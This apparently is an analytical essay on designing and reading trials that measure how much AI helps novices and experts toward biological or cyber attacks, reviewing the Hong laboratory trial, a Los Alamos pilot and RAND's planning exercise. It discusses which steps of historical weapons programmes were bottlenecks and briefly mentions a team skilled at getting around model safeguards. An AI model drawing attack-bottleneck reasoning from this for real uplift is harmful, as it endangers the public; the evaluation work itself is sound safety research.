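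Barring experts from using AI makes sense if the baseline is meant to show how much expertise helped before chatbots, and it keeps the baseline fixed as models improve. But an expert without AI is no longer a typical expert. If novices with AI score 30% and experts with AI score 75%, expertise still makes a large difference, even if novices with AI beat experts without it on the same test. Testing whether AI has made training unnecessary therefore requires giving AI to both groups.

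### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some people who work on biosecurity think novice trials measure the wrong thing. They argue that trained biologists know what to ask and can often spot a bad answer, and that many are held up by one specific gap in their knowledge, the kind a chatbot can fill. Biologists are therefore likely to get dangerous help from a model sooner than novices do, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will notice the danger late. Past attacks give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons. The FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

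In OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at best.

The main reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. If one person in a million would attempt a mass killing, a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would have about 300 would-be attackers without a biology PhD and 0.2 with one, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. With the uplift from the example, AI would add 60 successes among the novices (300 × 20%) and 0.03 among the experts (0.2 × 15%).

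Real weapons are much harder to make than the task in the example, and on a hard enough task AI can add more successes among experts than among novices. If AI raised the experts' chance of success by 10 points and the novices' by one in 100,000, it would add 0.02 successes among experts and 0.003 among novices. Novices would add more than experts if their uplift passed about one in 15,000, an effect too small for any trial to detect. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how often novices succeed at each stage of the work, and until recently nobody had measured their success rate even with the internet alone. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured that rate at 6.6% for part of the work.

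The head count also assumes that intent is equally common among trained and untrained people, and that nobody moves between the groups. But Aum recruited graduates, and a patient attacker could enrol on a course. Either would raise the number of trained attackers above 0.2.

Expert trials probably give better early warning than novice trials, but a small benefit to experts is only weak evidence that novices would also benefit little. Experts may gain little from a model because they already know the information it provides, which could be new and useful to a student. Developers whose policies set separate thresholds for novices and expert teams need evidence on both.

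Testing which group gains more takes a much larger trial than testing for the average uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed at about four times as large, assuming the difference between groups is as large as the uplift itself. In the example, average uplift is 17.5 points and the groups' uplift differs by only 5 points, so the trial would need about 50 times as many people as one testing for the average uplift.

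### Comparing experts with themselves

Experts are scarce, and they differ from one another far more than novices do. A researcher two years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years of virology both count as experts. If three such professors end up in the same arm of a small trial by chance, their experience could affect the results more than the AI does.

A crossover design avoids this by having every expert do one task with AI and a matched task without it. Half start with AI and half without, and the researchers also vary which task is done with AI. They then calculate the difference between each expert's two scores and average those differences across the group. A professor's long experience raises both scores, so it cancels out.

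The gain in precision depends on how consistent people are. Let *s* be the standard deviation of scores between people, *n* the number of experts, and ρ the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. If AI helps everyone about equally, the standard error of the estimated uplift is

2*s* / √*n* with two separate groups, and

*s* × √(2(1 − ρ) / *n*) with a crossover.

Suppose a trial has 12 experts, a standard deviation of 20 points, and a correlation of 0.7 between experts' scores with and without AI. The standard error of the estimated uplift is 11.5 points if the experts are split into two equal groups, and 4.5 points in a crossover, where each expert works both with and without AI. An uplift of 15 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with separate groups but fairly clear in a crossover. Separate groups would need about 80 experts in total to match the crossover's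 precision.

When each expert does one task with AI and one without, what she learns from the AI can carry over to the task without it. Researchers in a drug trial can wait for the first drug to leave the body before they give the second, but an expert will still know what she learned. Suppose the true uplift is 15 points, practice adds 5 points to everyone's second task, and having used AI first adds another 6 to the task without it. Experts who start without AI will show a difference of 15 + 5 = 20 points, and those who start with AI will show 15 − 5 − 6 = 4. The average is 12, which understates uplift by 3 points because averaging cancels the practice effect but only half of the carry-over.

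Researchers can reduce carry-over by choosing tasks that draw on different knowledge, though tasks that differ too much can't be compared fairly. They can also analyse only the first task each person did, which removes carry-over but loses most of the extra precision. The ten novices in Zhang's study who switched back and forth for two months could have carried over a good deal of biology. They probably didn't carry over much to the virology test, since their scores on it without AI stayed very low (0.051).

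Experts may also refuse to do the half of their tasks assigned without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a study with a related design, in which experienced programmers listed their upcoming tasks and then learned, at random for each one, whether they could use AI. The first round, in early 2025, found that AI made them 19% slower. When METR repeated the study from August 2025 with newer tools, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Ten programmers from the first round now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger because programmers held back the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour,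 which probably made this problem worse.

Researchers running a biology trial can avoid the missing tasks by setting the tasks themselves. They would still lose the experts who decline to take part, and those may be the ones who get the most from AI. METR expects that randomly assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would make this selection problem worse and reduce statistical power.

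Even a perfectly run crossover study can provide little evidence about people outside it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study, with five participants and 20 scientific papers, in which an AI agent helped people reproduce the papers' results faster. The effect was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show whether the agent helped in every field or only in some.

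### How well participants use the AI

How much a model helps someone depends partly on how good they are at using it. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete beginner at using AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

Zhang's participants were novices in biology but not all novices with AI, since some had worked on testing language models or writing prompts. They still got less out of the models than they could have. They used the Deep Research feature, which searches the web and writes a long report, on only 37.5% of the tasks where they had it. Most (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, but novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, presumably because the models were far better at biology than the people checking them. Deferring might not help in a laboratory or with a model that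 makes more mistakes. Participants who were completely sure of their answers were right only about 45% of the time, even with AI.

To deal with uneven skill, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested screening for it at recruitment, training everyone at the start, or adjusting for it in the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI skill and subject expertise beforehand, then randomising separately within each level of skill. Otherwise a small trial might put most of its skilled AI users in the control arm, where they can't use that skill, and measured uplift would be too low.

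Average users can reasonably represent people who act on impulse, but a determined attacker would practise, read other people's tips and try several models. Safeguards are aimed mainly at the people most likely to succeed, so I think a trial that informs safeguards should include an arm with serious training in the model being tested, as well as an arm of ordinary users and the score of the AI alone. The control arm should get equally serious training in searching the scientific literature. Otherwise, the measured benefit of AI will include the benefit of good teaching.

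Looking at the best few participants is a poor substitute for the training, because it mostly picks out the lucky ones. If 20 equally skilled people each answer ten questions, with a 30% chance of getting any one right, the best of them will probably get at least six right, which is twice the average.

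## How the length of the task changes measured uplift

Participants need time to practice, and researchers decide how much they get. A longer trial would probably raise both the 30% and the 10% in the invented example, and the uplift could grow or shrink. Readers often can't account for the trial's length. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' published reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through an intensive planning exercise.

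### When the clock stops

Suppose half the people without AI finish a task within 40 days, and half the people with AI finish within 30. Suppose also that finishing times are exponential, meaning that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing tomorrow as on any other day. The share of people who have finished by day *t* is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/40) without AI, and

1 − 2^(−*t*/30) with it.

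AI makes people 1.33 times as fast throughout, but the measured uplift depends on when the trial ends:

| Trial ends on | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 16% | 21% | 5 points | 1.30 |
| Day 30 | 41% | 50% | 9 points | 1.23 |
| Day 60 | 65% | 75% | 10 points | 1.16 |
| Day 200 | 97% | 99% | 2 points | 1.02 |

The ratio falls steadily because the slower group catches up. The difference rises until about day 50 and then falls too.

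Exponential finishing times imply that a few people finish on the first day, which isn't realistic for most laboratory work. Suppose instead that finishing times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days, and that the average is 40 days without AI and 30 with it. By day 20, 2.3% of people without AI have finished, compared with 16% of those with it, which is a sevenfold uplift. By day 60 the ratio is again 1.02. So converting a ratio from a two-day trial into one for a two-month project requires knowing how finishing times are distributed.

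The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed this effect on one fairly easy task, accurate pipetting. Half the AI group passed within about two days and half the internet group within three, a statistically significant difference in speed. But participants could keep trying for eight weeks, and by the end 82% of the AI group and 78% of the internet group had passed, a ratio of only 1.05.

### Measuring time instead of success

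A time-to-completion curve shows the share of each group that has finished by each day, so readers can look up the uplift at any deadline up to the end of the trial. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier curve, counts people who leave early only up to the day they left and assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed. If people leave because they are failing, the curve will overstate how many people would have finished.

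To reduce the curve to one number, researchers can use the restricted mean time, which is the average time to finish, counting anyone still unfinished at the end as having taken the whole trial. In the exponential example, the restricted mean for a 60-day trial is 37.3 days without AI and 32.5 with it, so AI saves 4.8 days. In a 200-day trial, it saves 13 days. This measure also depends on when the trial stops, but a longer trial brings it closer to the true average saving of 14.4 days, whereas the risk ratio moves closer to 1, which hides the effect.

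On the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found restricted means of 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without. This six-day saving was statistically significant, although the difference in final success rates was not. The median times were 31 and 45 days. The three harder tasks had no median because fewer than half of either group finished. The restricted mean can also hide a small saving when some participants never finish. In pipetting, about a fifth never passed and were each counted as taking 53 days, which obscured a typical saving of one day, and the restricted means did not differ significantly.

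Comparing only the people who finished can hide most of the effect. In the exponential example with a 60-day limit, the average finisher takes 25 days without AI and 23 with it. The speed-up appears to be 1.07 instead of 1.33, because AI helps some slower people finish within the limit, and their times raise the AI group's average.

When scores rise gradually during a task, researchers can instead fix the score and compare how long people take to reach it. The pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make an AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast. This method doesn't work when the only result is a pass or fail at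 the end.

A model that only saves time can still help an attacker who has no fixed deadline, because the police have less time to find a shorter project. Suppose there is about a 5% chance each day that somebody discovers the project and stops it. In the exponential example, 26% of attackers then eventually finish without AI and 32% with it. The ratio is 1.23, much closer to the result of a 30-day trial than to that of a 200-day one.

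### Many steps in a row

Longer tasks usually have more steps, and failing at any one of them can end the project. Suppose a project has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 30% and 40%. The chance of completing all three is

0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 6%.

If AI raises the success rate 1.25-fold at each of the three steps, the rates rise from 50%, 30% and 40% to 62.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The chance of completing the project nearly doubles, from 6% to 11.7%, because 1.25³ = 1.95. Researchers who tested only one step would have found a 1.25-fold increase.

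The effect is stronger with more steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests AI working alone on two simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes that whole attack 19% of the time. Raising the success rate at each step to 98% raises the completion rate to 52%.

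AI may not help equally at every step. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI helps researchers less with laboratory experiments than with other work. Suppose the third step in the example is difficult hands-on work that succeeds only 5% of the time, with or without AI. The chance of completing the project is then 0.75% without AI and 1.17% with it. The ratio is still 1.56 because AI helps with the other two steps, but a trial with 75 people in each group would produce, on average, less than one success per group. Among 1,000 attackers, AI would add about four successes.

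That is reassuring only while the third step stays hard. If a later model raised its success rate from 5% to 40%, completions with AI would rise eightfold, to 9.4%, because AI had already raised success rates on the earlier steps. Attackers may also find a way around the step. One of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

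Multiplying success rates assumes that whether a person passes one step is unrelated to their chances at the next, which is rarely true. In the laboratory trial, multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. Capable and persistent people tend to succeed at every task, and participants couldn't attempt the virus production task until they had succeeded at cell culture. Testing each step separately on different people and multiplying the results could therefore give an estimate for the whole project that is several times too low.

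Extra time also lets people retry failed steps, which counteracts the multiplication of uplift across steps. With four independent tries at each of the original three steps, the chance of completing the project rises from 6% to 62% without AI, and from 11.7% to 78% with it. The ratio falls from 1.95 to 1.26, while the difference grows from 6 points to 16. A single-attempt trial is a better guide to projects where one failure uses up scarce material or attracts attention, while a trial with unlimited attempts better fits projects where mistakes have little consequence.

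### Learning during the trial

So far the participants' skill has stayed the same, but beginners get better at the task over time, and those with AI also get better at using it. Suppose researchers test both groups in week 1 and again in week 8 on equally hard tasks, and the internet group's success rate rises from 10% to 30%. If AI mainly supplies knowledge that people can also pick up from textbooks, the AI group might go from 30% to 40%, and uplift would fall from 20 points to 10. If the hard part is learning to use the AI well, the AI group might go from 12% to 60%, and uplift would grow from 2 points to 30.

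There is little evidence about which pattern is more common. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one inexperienced person for almost a year as they learned to attack computer systems with an AI tool. The goal was to match or beat the 29 people who had taken part in a security competition the year before. A study of one person can describe learning in detail, but it can't show how much of the progress came from the tool and how much would have come from practice alone.

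During a long trial, both the participants and the AI may improve. Six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and participants got access to it. If the AI group had pulled ahead in the last two weeks, it would have been impossible to tell whether practice or the new model was responsible.

Researchers could partly separate the two kinds of learning by adding a short final test in which they randomly reassign who has AI. The results would show how much the people who lost AI had learned about the task, and how much knowing the subject helps new AI users.

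### Milestones in place of completion

Few people finish a long, hard task (only nine of 153 did in the laboratory trial), so researchers often score how far each person gets. Several of Paskov's interviewees recommended scoring sub-tasks for this reason. Medical researchers have the same problem, and use measures such as blood pressure as a stand-in for heart attacks that may be years away.

A milestone gives the right risk ratio for completion only if the people who reach it are equally likely to go on and finish in both groups. In general,

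completion ratio = milestone ratio × (share of milestone-reachers who finish with AI ÷ share who finish without it).

Two tasks from the laboratory trial show how this can go:

| Task | Group | Reached the milestone | Finished | Share who went on to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | Internet only | 49 | 42 | 86% |
| Cell culture | AI | 58 | 53 | 91% |
| Molecular cloning | Internet only | 18 | 14 | 78% |
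| Molecular cloning | AI | 22 | 12 | 55% |

In cell culture, most people who reached the milestone finished, so the milestone predicted completion well. In cloning, the AI group was ahead at the milestone but behind at the end. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the reversal, but it would also occur if people got early help from AI and then got stuck.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people reach a milestone without AI, and six of them finish. With AI, 90 reach it. If the extra 40 were as capable as the original 50, about 11 people would finish in all. But AI may have helped them through the opening steps without teaching them what they need for the rest. If only 1% of them can finish, the total stays at about six, so the milestone ratio is 1.8 but the completion ratio is 1.07. RAND's cyber trial is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because novices gained most on the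 first questions of each attack (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

A milestone is therefore more useful when it comes after the hardest step, and it has to be something people must achieve to finish. On the virus production task, 10 people in the AI group reached the milestone but 14 succeeded. The milestone measured a different quantity from the final test, and the researchers had lowered the threshold for success after the trial ended (though before they knew who was in which group).

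Loose scoring can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation for a failure. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials for the cloning task. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had failed at the hands-on work. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks, they found that many had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. On that count, the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%, instead of 21%, and many of the failures would be due to the models' advice rather than the participants' lab work.

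Some tasks have no clear end point. *Beyond Automation* (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to find weaknesses in a test network, with or without an AI coding agent, and scored each finding by its severity. This method credits partial progress and lets people take different approaches. But a finding with no demonstrated impact earns one point and a medium-severity finding earns three, so if the points are added up, three findings with no demonstrated impact count as much as one medium-severity weakness. An AI could then raise people's scores by helping them write longer reports, even if it didn't help them break in.

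### RAND's 2024 planning exercise

A written plan is also a milestone, and it comes early. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the best-known exercise of this kind. It compared 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. In each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023, with a different model for each team.

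Experts scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean. This helps account for plans being chains of steps, in which a strong part can't make up for a hopeless one. One team scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives √(4.5 × 1.25) = 2.37, compared with 2.9 for an ordinary average.

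Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to carry out. With only four internet-only teams, the exercise could have missed a sizeable effect. Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Of three extra teams outside the main comparison, two with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last among all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, came first, apparently by reading the scientific literature carefully. (Its plan also skipped a final round of grading that lowered the other plans' scores.)

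Seven weeks may have been long enough to hide some of the models' usefulness. One team said its model "just saves time", but saving time raises a finished plan's score only if the team uses that time to improve the plan. Other teams lost time checking the model's answers or arguing with it when it refused. Either way, the result is very weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The exercise stopped at planning, so nobody had to obtain materials, do laboratory work, notice that an experiment had gone wrong, or keep a group together and undetected for months. Mouton and colleagues expected these later steps to be harder than the planning. If AI helps less with them, as the laboratory results suggest, a planning exercise will overstate AI's effect on real attacks. But a planning exercise also leaves out feedback. A real attacker whose experiment fails learns that the plan was wrong and can ask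 the model why, whereas the RAND teams never found out which parts of their plans would have failed. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such studies should shape future research and not count as conclusive, which I think was the right reading even at the time.

### How long real projects took

The laboratory trial gave each novice 156 hours over eight weeks, about a month of full-time work. Documented weapons programmes lasted much longer. Iraq revived its biological weapons programme in 1985 and filled its first biological weapons in late 1990. Aum Shinrikyo began its biological work in 1990 and was still failing at it in 1993. It started work on sarin that year, about two years before the subway attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a partial exception. FBI investigators noted that the suspect worked unusual late-night hours in his laboratory in the weeks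 before each mailing, but he already had decades of training, the equipment and the bacteria.

Major intrusions into computer networks have also taken months, compared with eight hours in RAND's cyber trial. The attackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Thieves spent about a year inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank before they stole $81 million in February 2016. The intruders who hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds had access by September 2019, and nobody exposed them until December 2020. Ransomware gangs, who care less about staying hidden, often need only days.

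None of these figures shows how long the technical work itself takes, because weapons programmes wait for money, staff and political decisions, and intruders go slowly on purpose to avoid detection. There are also few cases to learn from, at least in biology. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Past intrusions may also be a poor guide to future ones if AI does more of the work. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a UK government estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber task AI can complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months.

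So a trial doesn't have to last five years to be informative, but it should include the steps where real projects got stuck. The Aum cult had money, time and plenty of plans, but Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of its botulinum toxin attacks to a poor understanding of the bacterium. Eight weeks of laboratory work could show whether AI helps with a problem like that, even where a much longer planning exercise might not.

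## The laboratory trials with novices

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. When Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, they could cite only three earlier studies of hands-on work, all small, short or both. One came from the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of biological laboratory work. They randomly chose five to use both the internet and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). The other five had only the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. They worked separately and had two attempts.

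The researchers recorded whether each person passed each day's stage, then tested the final samples for the protein:

| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group was ahead on every line, but this is very weak evidence of uplift. Seven people finished within two attempts, so the two groups could not tie, and the AI group would have come out ahead half the time even if AI made no difference. Even the widest gap, three finishers against one on the first attempt, would arise by chance about one time in four.

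A specialist also helped participants when they said they were stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, and gave them brief guidance before a second attempt. The internet group's three out of five is therefore probably higher than people would manage alone, and the specialist may have given that group some of the help that only the AI group would otherwise have had.

The researchers' observations of people at work are more informative than the scores. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues came to think that such studies should describe how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. They also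 recommended choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, to leave room for uplift. The next trial ended up with such a task, though its designers had expected many more people to succeed.

### 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological fields.

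Before random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The warm-up was accurate pipetting, the three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring RNA. Together they stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

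The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and switch between them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

Hong and colleagues took unusual care to prevent bias. They registered the trial's endpoint, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began, and the full statistical plan before they knew who was in which group. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who tested them couldn't tell which ones came from people with AI. The groups worked in separate rooms on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, with AI tools and messaging apps blocked for the internet group. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally. Even if all four had used it throughout,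 this would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
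| All three core tasks (the endpoint) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. This is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value. The researchers also tested four tasks separately as secondary outcomes. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, at least one p-value that low would occur about one time in five.

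There is better evidence that AI sped up cell culture, by about six days on average. People with AI also needed fewer attempts, a median of three instead of four.

Participants' reasoning ability predicted success at cell culture about as strongly as access to AI did. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding as average scorers, and those with access to AI had about 1.8 times the odds of those without it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's benefit depended on reasoning score or on experience with biology or AI, but a trial of this size could easily miss such differences.

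### How one trial supports two readings

People have cited the trial both as evidence that AI doesn't help novices and as evidence that it probably does. Each reading has some support in a different part of the data.

The endpoint result depends on only nine people, and it does not distinguish somebody who completed two of the tasks from somebody who left in the first week. At the top of its interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The result is correctly described as "no significant effect", which is a much weaker claim than "no effect".

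The five tasks together provide far more information. The 77 people with AI passed 150 tasks, an average of 1.95 each, and the 76 with only the internet passed 129, an average of 1.70. The ratio of these averages is 1.15, but this simple count gives a lot of weight to pipetting, where so many of the internet-only group succeeded that the ratio for that task couldn't have exceeded 1.3.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A model of this kind assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related without being identical, so a task with few successes borrows information from the others. It also allows for some people being better at everything. For a typical task of this sort, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all comes out at 85.5%, or odds of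 about six to one. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the endpoint by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different quantities.)

The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the AI group did better on the other tasks. This adjustment is reasonable if AI's effects are similar across tasks, but cloning could be an exception because the AI models were bad at part of it. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results. They compared four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar estimates overall but differed on individual tasks.

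The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers defined for the last four tasks, which is another sign of a modest benefit. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) The only exception was the final step of cloning. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 180,000 tries. But they are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at each later step. A better comparison would be four coin tosses, one for each task, which all come up heads one time in 16.

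The count also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. For virus production, they judged one of the 22 steps by a looser standard than the milestone they had registered in advance, which ten people in each group reached. In an analysis of how far people got on each task, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

Modest help with individual tasks is therefore more likely than no help. It is much less certain whether that help makes novices more likely to finish the whole sequence, which matters more for judging the danger. People with AI led at the early steps partly because they were more likely to start a task at all. That would not help an attacker who is already determined to start.

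### What the trial left out

The participants started in a working laboratory, whereas a real attacker would first have to obtain materials and equipment. Leaving out this step affects the two measures of uplift differently. In the invented example, novices succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it. Suppose they must also set up a laboratory first, and 20% manage that without AI and 30% with it. The whole project then succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 9% with it, so the risk ratio rises from 3 to 4.5, but the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 7. If AI doesn't help with the setup, the ratio stays at 3 and the difference falls to 4 points. A trial that starts in a finished laboratory will therefore overstate the number of extra successes, and it will understate the ratio if AI helps with the setup.

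Hong and colleagues also simplified the cloning and supplied materials separately for each task, so participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. This probably raised success rates in both groups. It could have raised or lowered the ratio, depending on how much AI helps with planning and combining the tasks.

The researchers released the tasks in stages, so people had about 53 days for cell culture, 44 for cloning, 39 for virus production and 23 for RNA measurement. If AI mainly saves time, its risk ratio should be highest for the tasks with the shortest deadlines. Virus production and RNA measurement had the highest ratios, 1.54 and 1.58, but their intervals are so wide that chance could easily explain the pattern. Deadlines also weren't the only difference between tasks, because GPT-5 was available for more than half of the time allowed for RNA measurement.

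Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Fifty-three people with AI qualified, compared with 42 without, a ratio of 1.25, and this accounts for about half of the AI group's lead on virus production. Of those who qualified, 26% with AI and 21% without succeeded at virus production, a ratio of 1.23. Multiplying the two ratios gives the overall 1.54. AI may have helped less able people through the first task, so the second ratio is not a clean measure of AI's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting everyone attempt each stage even if they failed the one before, which would avoid this problem.

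The rules also barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions. That probably makes uplift look larger than it would be for an attacker who can study in their own time. Searching for an answer during a four-hour session takes time away from the bench, and a chatbot can shorten the search. If study at home were allowed, people with only the internet could do that reading without losing laboratory time. The rule also disadvantaged the AI group, though less, because they couldn't practise with the models between sessions.

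The eight-week limit probably hid some of AI's benefit. About 94% of participants had not completed the core sequence when the trial ended, so if AI mainly speeds people up, the difference in success rates would still have been growing. But many people with AI were stuck on cloning, and the models might have kept giving them the same wrong advice if the trial had run longer.

Nobody has measured any of these effects, so there is no sound way to correct the 1.42 for them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

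### Why high benchmark scores led to little uplift

According to Righetti, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models from the same period had also greatly helped novices answer the written biology questions in Zhang's study. Something about laboratory work must have kept most of that knowledge from helping the novices in Cambridge.

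Many people blame a lack of tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants' opinions lend this explanation some support. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a movement or a healthy dish of cells looks like.

The results don't fit this explanation well. AI should have helped little with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, and most with the desk work in the cloning task. But the AI group had its clearest advantage in cell culture and fell slightly behind in cloning. Cell culture was also easier than the researchers had expected, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a teacher.

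Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. The trial suggests that the easiest skills may take less time than they estimate, since half of the internet group passed the pipetting test within about three days. They also point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 as a sign that ordinary people can acquire basic laboratory skills. That is less convincing evidence about someone working alone, because students have teachers.

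Wrong advice from the models better explains the cloning result. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a similar weakness. In the institute's tests, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to complete it, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

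A model can give a novice bad advice on a subject where it scores well on benchmarks, because experts write the benchmark questions. Experts use the right technical terms and include the facts that matter, while a novice may leave out a crucial detail. Rodriguez and colleagues, who read the trial's transcripts, found that the mid-2025 models were much less reliable when people wrote poor prompts. The benchmarks may also have been too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a new test based on raw data from routine experiments, acknowledges that existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations.

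Poor prompts are one form of weak elicitation, which means failing to get an AI system to perform as well as it can. The trial showed other signs of it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of failed experiments. Some participants hardly used the models at all.

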